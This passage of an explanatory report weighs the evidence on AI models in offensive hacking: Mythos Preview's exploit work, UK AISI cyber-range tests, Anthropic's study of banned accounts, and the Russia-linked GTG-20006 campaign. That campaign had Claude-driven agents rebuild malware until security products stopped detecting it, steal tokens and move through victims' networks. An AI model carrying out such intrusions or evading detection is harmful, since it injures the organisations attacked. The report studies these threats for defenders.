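Mythos Preview also failed at some tasks. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but had not exploited any of them remotely. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

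Anthropic withheld most of the evidence for its larger claim, that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch yet, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. The estimate of thousands depends on the remaining reports being about as reliable, but they may not be, because Anthropic sends the most severe ones to its reviewers first.

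Anthropic published hashes, short codes computed from a file, for some of the withheld documents. It promised to release each of these documents within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed since April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash does not show what a file contains, and that the file "could be empty". Even so, the hashes make it harder to invent a discovery afterwards. Because Anthropic also withheld the model, an outsider could not simply repeat the experiment as Heelan had in 2024.

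Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in a later post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that they worried most about the model's ability to combine exploits into a complete attack. Another later post covers flaws that have a patch but remain open on computers that haven't installed it. Writing an exploit for such a flaw used to take weeks, and Anthropic says AI has largely removed this delay. It adds that attackers must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

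There is also some evidence about how much skill an attacker needs. Anthropic says engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* discusses contest problems that were too hard for people who had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. People who know nothing about hacking can now solve all of these problems in under an hour with Claude Code.

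### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos Preview on its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

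These targets were easy in some respects because AISI gave the model access to the network, there were no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

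The results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. A state-sponsored group can afford many more attempts than a typical test includes.

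The strongest results so far are for OpenAI's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Real products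 can still be harder than a range. When the testing company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot check the details. By Anthropic's account, the government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, so officials who knew of them seem to have taken them seriously. The findings are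 about mathematics, so they are little evidence of how well a model can run an attack on a network.

### Long attacks in 2025

In 2025 there was good reason to think that a model could not carry out a long attack alone. Models without a toolkit failed the June tests, and none finished The Last Ones until April 2026. But Anthropic had not described Claude as working alone. GTG-1002's operators had built a framework for it and made the main decisions. The closest test to that arrangement was in June 2025, when models with Incalmo fully compromised half of the networks. That result also fits Klein's remark that the framework was the hardest part to build. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly concludes that the case is consistent with models giving useful help when they have supporting software and human assistance, but not with full autonomy.

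The later results are weaker evidence about the campaign. Anthropic detected it before releasing Sonnet 4.5, so the attackers almost certainly used an older model than the one that stole data from the simulated Equifax network, and a much weaker one than Mythos Preview. By December 2026 it was no longer reasonable to argue that models couldn't carry out long attacks, at least on networks without active defenders. Dan Tentler's narrower doubt about GTG-1002 remains, and the logs he asked for would still be the best way to settle it.

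## Later records of attackers using Claude

In 2026 Anthropic published two larger records of people misusing Claude: a statistical study of banned accounts in June and a set of case studies in September. Outsiders can check very little of the statistical study but more of the case studies, because Microsoft had investigated part of one case itself.

### The study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. They excluded other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. They summarized what each account had done, picked out the techniques and matched them to catalogue entries, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

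Most of the accounts used Claude to help prepare attacks. About 67 per cent used it to develop malware, and about 65 per cent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement (moving through a victim's network), as GTG-1002 had. Four in five accounts had misused Claude Code, so most had an agent available but didn't use it for lateral movement.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues used addition so that a case would register even when one component was missing. Their examples include a beginner with no bad intent who accidentally produces a self-spreading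 exploit, and a criminal who builds malware but has no known victim. This is a sensible way to decide which accounts deserve attention, but a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded or even took place.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. If each half contained about 400 accounts, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups may not be comparable. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, since the share would rise if Anthropic got better at finding the more dangerous users. Claude also improved during the year. Because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person making the same request could have scored higher in the second half.

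Some evidence suggests that attackers' behaviour changed too. The researchers saw 8.9 per cent more use of Claude to list the accounts on a target's systems and 6.2 per cent more use for automated exfiltration. Use for developing tools fell by 12 per cent. These changes are in the direction Anthropic describes but are small compared with the jump in risk scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves.

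Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The researchers call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. The difference is probably due partly to the scoring, because they gave lateral movement and similar activities the highest risk weights.

GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, with 30 techniques, though several low-risk accounts used more. The group's techniques included logging in to other machines through SSH, a standard tool for remote access, and packaging stolen data for removal. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it used Claude Code to chain these techniques together. ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of orchestration. The technique counts therefore leave out the feature Anthropic considers most important, and outsiders have to trust the company's judgement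 that GTG-1002 deserved the top score. The researchers also say the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but they don't name any.

Readers can explore the combined results in an interactive chart, but they can't check whether Anthropic classified a particular account correctly because it anonymised the data. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic had supplied the analysis. Each account also doesn't necessarily represent a different attacker, since GTG-1002 spread its work across many accounts and other groups may have done so too.

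The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude so that Anthropic cannot watch them. The study could therefore understate attackers' use of AI inside networks, even if better detection makes the rise look larger than it is.

### The Russia-linked campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most detailed hacking case is GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

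The group targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than twenty organisations. As in 2025, this blurs the difference between targets and victims, because Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance. The attackers did take email from at least eight organisations and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

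According to Anthropic, the group used AI at every stage. The most novel part was a loop for keeping its malware hidden:

1. Agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware.
2. When a product did, the agents changed the malware and rebuilt it.
3. They repeated this until the product no longer flagged it.
4. They then placed the new version on a temporary server, ready for the next attack.

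Other workflows registered domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and checked whether anyone had fallen for them. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through networks under the operators' direction. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens, which keep a user logged in, and copied files from victims' cloud storage, all without human involvement.

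The human operators mostly stepped in to refine the instructions behind these workflows. They also chose each target. Anthropic is inconsistent about how autonomous this was. Early in the report it cites GTG-20006 as its example of AI's increasingly autonomous role, but at the end it puts the group's attacks in the middle of its range of autonomy, below several criminal operations. This is probably because the malware loop and the scheduled jobs ran by themselves while people directed the break-ins.

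Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who used to slow attackers down by learning to detect their tools. It says attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory". That qualification matters because Anthropic does not say how long attackers took to rebuild their tools or how often the rebuilds worked.

### What Microsoft confirmed

On 31 July, six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) published its own investigation of one part of the campaign. Since early May, it had seen attackers tampering with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues in several countries. When a device joins such a network, it automatically checks whether it has an internet connection. The attackers intercepted this check and sent the guest to a page offering a fake update, which installed malware. From mid-July, some pages instead told guests to enter a code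 on Microsoft's real login page. Entering the code signed the attackers in to the guest's account.

Microsoft did not yet know how the attackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks, but it suspected a service that several venues shared, because their equipment was similar. Anthropic's later account fits this well. According to Anthropic, the group compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, where it used stolen administrators' credentials and changed the DNS records, which direct a device to the right server.

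Anthropic's and Microsoft's accounts also match in smaller details. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that used the name "Cloud Sync Service" and a control panel labelled "CloudSync Console". Both companies report that the attackers' malware stopped a victim's security software from updating.

Microsoft published four domains, six internet addresses, two file fingerprints, and searches that defenders can run on their own records. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise, which it had not done for GTG-1002. A company whose staff stayed at an affected hotel can therefore look for signs of the attack without relying on Microsoft's or Anthropic's word.

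Microsoft offers much less evidence about AI. It says the attackers used AI to support "a significant portion of these operations", but it doesn't name Claude or any other model. Its one specific clue is a password-stealing script whose consistent style and detailed comments suggested that its author might have used AI. Some of the comments explained how the code avoided particular Microsoft detections. This fits Anthropic's account of Claude reworking malware after a security product had flagged it, but a careful human programmer could have left the same comments. None of the evidence Microsoft published shows an AI running commands on a victim's computer.

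Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. Its general statement about AI may therefore depend on what those companies told it, and the attackers may have used OpenAI's models as well. Microsoft independently confirms the hotel attacks, and its account makes it plausible that AI wrote some of the code. Anthropic is still the only source for what Claude did. Unlike Microsoft, it also describes the stolen drone software and the North African identity records.

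Outside investigators did not fully agree about which Russian agency was responsible. The security firm ReliaQuest had described a similar hotel campaign a week before Microsoft. According to CPO Magazine, that campaign was linked to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. Microsoft thinks APT28 and Midnight Blizzard use similar methods but operate separately. Its published reasons for naming Midnight Blizzard are similarities in phishing methods, email theft and choice of victims.

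### Has the GTG-1002 method spread?

Anthropic claims that the operating model it documented in November 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Its other hacking cases are the main evidence for this.

GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates in Hunan province and targeted about fifty organisations. It used agents to take apart the software of network devices, suggest possible flaws, write exploits and test them on copies in a lab. In a month, one such workflow produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls possible unknown vulnerabilities, which isn't a count of working exploits. It is unclear how far the group's foreign attacks got, because Anthropic says that the group's hands-on work was exclusively against victims in China, but also that the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

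The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, were less selective. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another attack, a criminal took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work" but, as with GTG-1002, doesn't say how it measured this.

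The table compares these groups with a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, and a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, as Anthropic describes them.

| Group | Type of attacker | What AI did with little supervision | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state espionage | Rebuilt malware, renewed stolen tokens, copied cloud files | Chose each target, refined the workflows |
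| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searched for vulnerabilities, collected documents on a schedule | Built the tools, took part in break-ins |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Searched for credentials, stole data in bulk | Set general goals, demanded payment |
| GTG-50020 | Financially motivated criminal | Tested and exploited web applications | Set the scope for each target |
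| GTG-50029 | Lone hacktivist | Explored targets, reviewed code, checked findings | Directed the agents, published stolen data |

The hacktivist is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. Working alone with stolen access to Claude, this person attacked 42 political parties, media organisations and related targets, and got inside at least 14, or a third, compared with perhaps four in thirty for GTG-1002. The comparison is rough, since a think tank's website is usually easier to break into than a bank, but it still suggests that an attacker no longer needs a well-resourced team to run this kind of campaign.

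The claim holds in a narrow sense, because Anthropic found at least one state-linked group, one criminal operation and one hacktivist who used agents for several stages of an attack. These cases don't show that such use is common among state-linked groups, criminals or hacktivists. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". In the June study, which ended in March 2026, few accounts used Claude for lateral movement. The share may have risen since, but the September report has no comparable figure.

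The word "proliferated" also suggests that the other attackers learned from GTG-1002, but Anthropic gives no evidence of that. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, and may have arrived at a similar method simply because those tools were available.

Anthropic says that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. It also says that in several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. High autonomy lets an attacker go after more victims at lower cost, but it doesn't indicate how much damage each attack does.

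### A warmer reception

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, says that security experts largely applauded the September report. Martin notes that Anthropic included indicators of compromise and analysed several campaigns in depth, and contrasts this with OpenAI's reporting on misuse.

The remaining complaint was that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without knowing how many attackers it banned, or how many people use Claude for legitimate security work, readers cannot tell whether the five groups in the table are rare exceptions or a small sample of a much larger number. Readers cannot work this out from the June study either, because it leaves out an unknown number of banned accounts.

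David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worried about press coverage of the report. He expected some of it to say that criminals had used Claude without adding that the public knew about it only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote, as Martin reports. Google publishes AI models too, so his employer would benefit from sympathetic coverage of such disclosures. But he is right about the incentive, because a company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will appear to have a bigger problem than one that doesn't look. Requiring disclosure, as he suggests, would help, and a rule could also require the overall figures that Anthropic left out.

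### Evidence from governments and victims

The most useful outside evidence came in autumn 2026 from people who investigate break-ins. It is about attacks using AI in general and does not identify Claude.

British officials saw little change at first. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had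 still not seen exploitation increase to match the number of newly discovered flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because AI-assisted attacks can increase a great deal without keeping pace with the large number of new vulnerabilities. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that security companies were also tracking a rise.

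The NCSC found that agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough but exploited no new weaknesses. The agents' tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might not be. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

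These findings support both sides of the 2025 dispute. Kevin Beaumont had argued that existing defences would probably catch GTG-1002's familiar tools, and the NCSC's advice is much the same. Anthropic had argued that AI would let attackers do far more with familiar techniques, and the NCSC also found this. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to free attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

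One victim, the European Commission, has spoken publicly. It confirmed that it had detected an "AI-generated cybercampaign" on 22 October and had temporarily taken several applications offline, according to Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission did not name the tool, but Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as Artex, an open-source framework that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, adds that the FBI had warned of criminals and state-backed groups using Artex against dozens of sectors. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

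That speed makes Anthropic's September cases more believable, since it had reported that one ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The Commission's case also suggests that investigators can sometimes recognise an AI attack from the victim's side when the attackers use a public framework. GTG-1002 built its own framework, so its victims would have had a harder time recognising the attack. Even with Artex, investigators can't tell from the tool alone which model was behind it or how often a person stepped in.

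On 1 December the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It based this warning on the progress of the most advanced models, which by then could do considerably more than the Claude models in Anthropic's September cases. Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its other most capable models.
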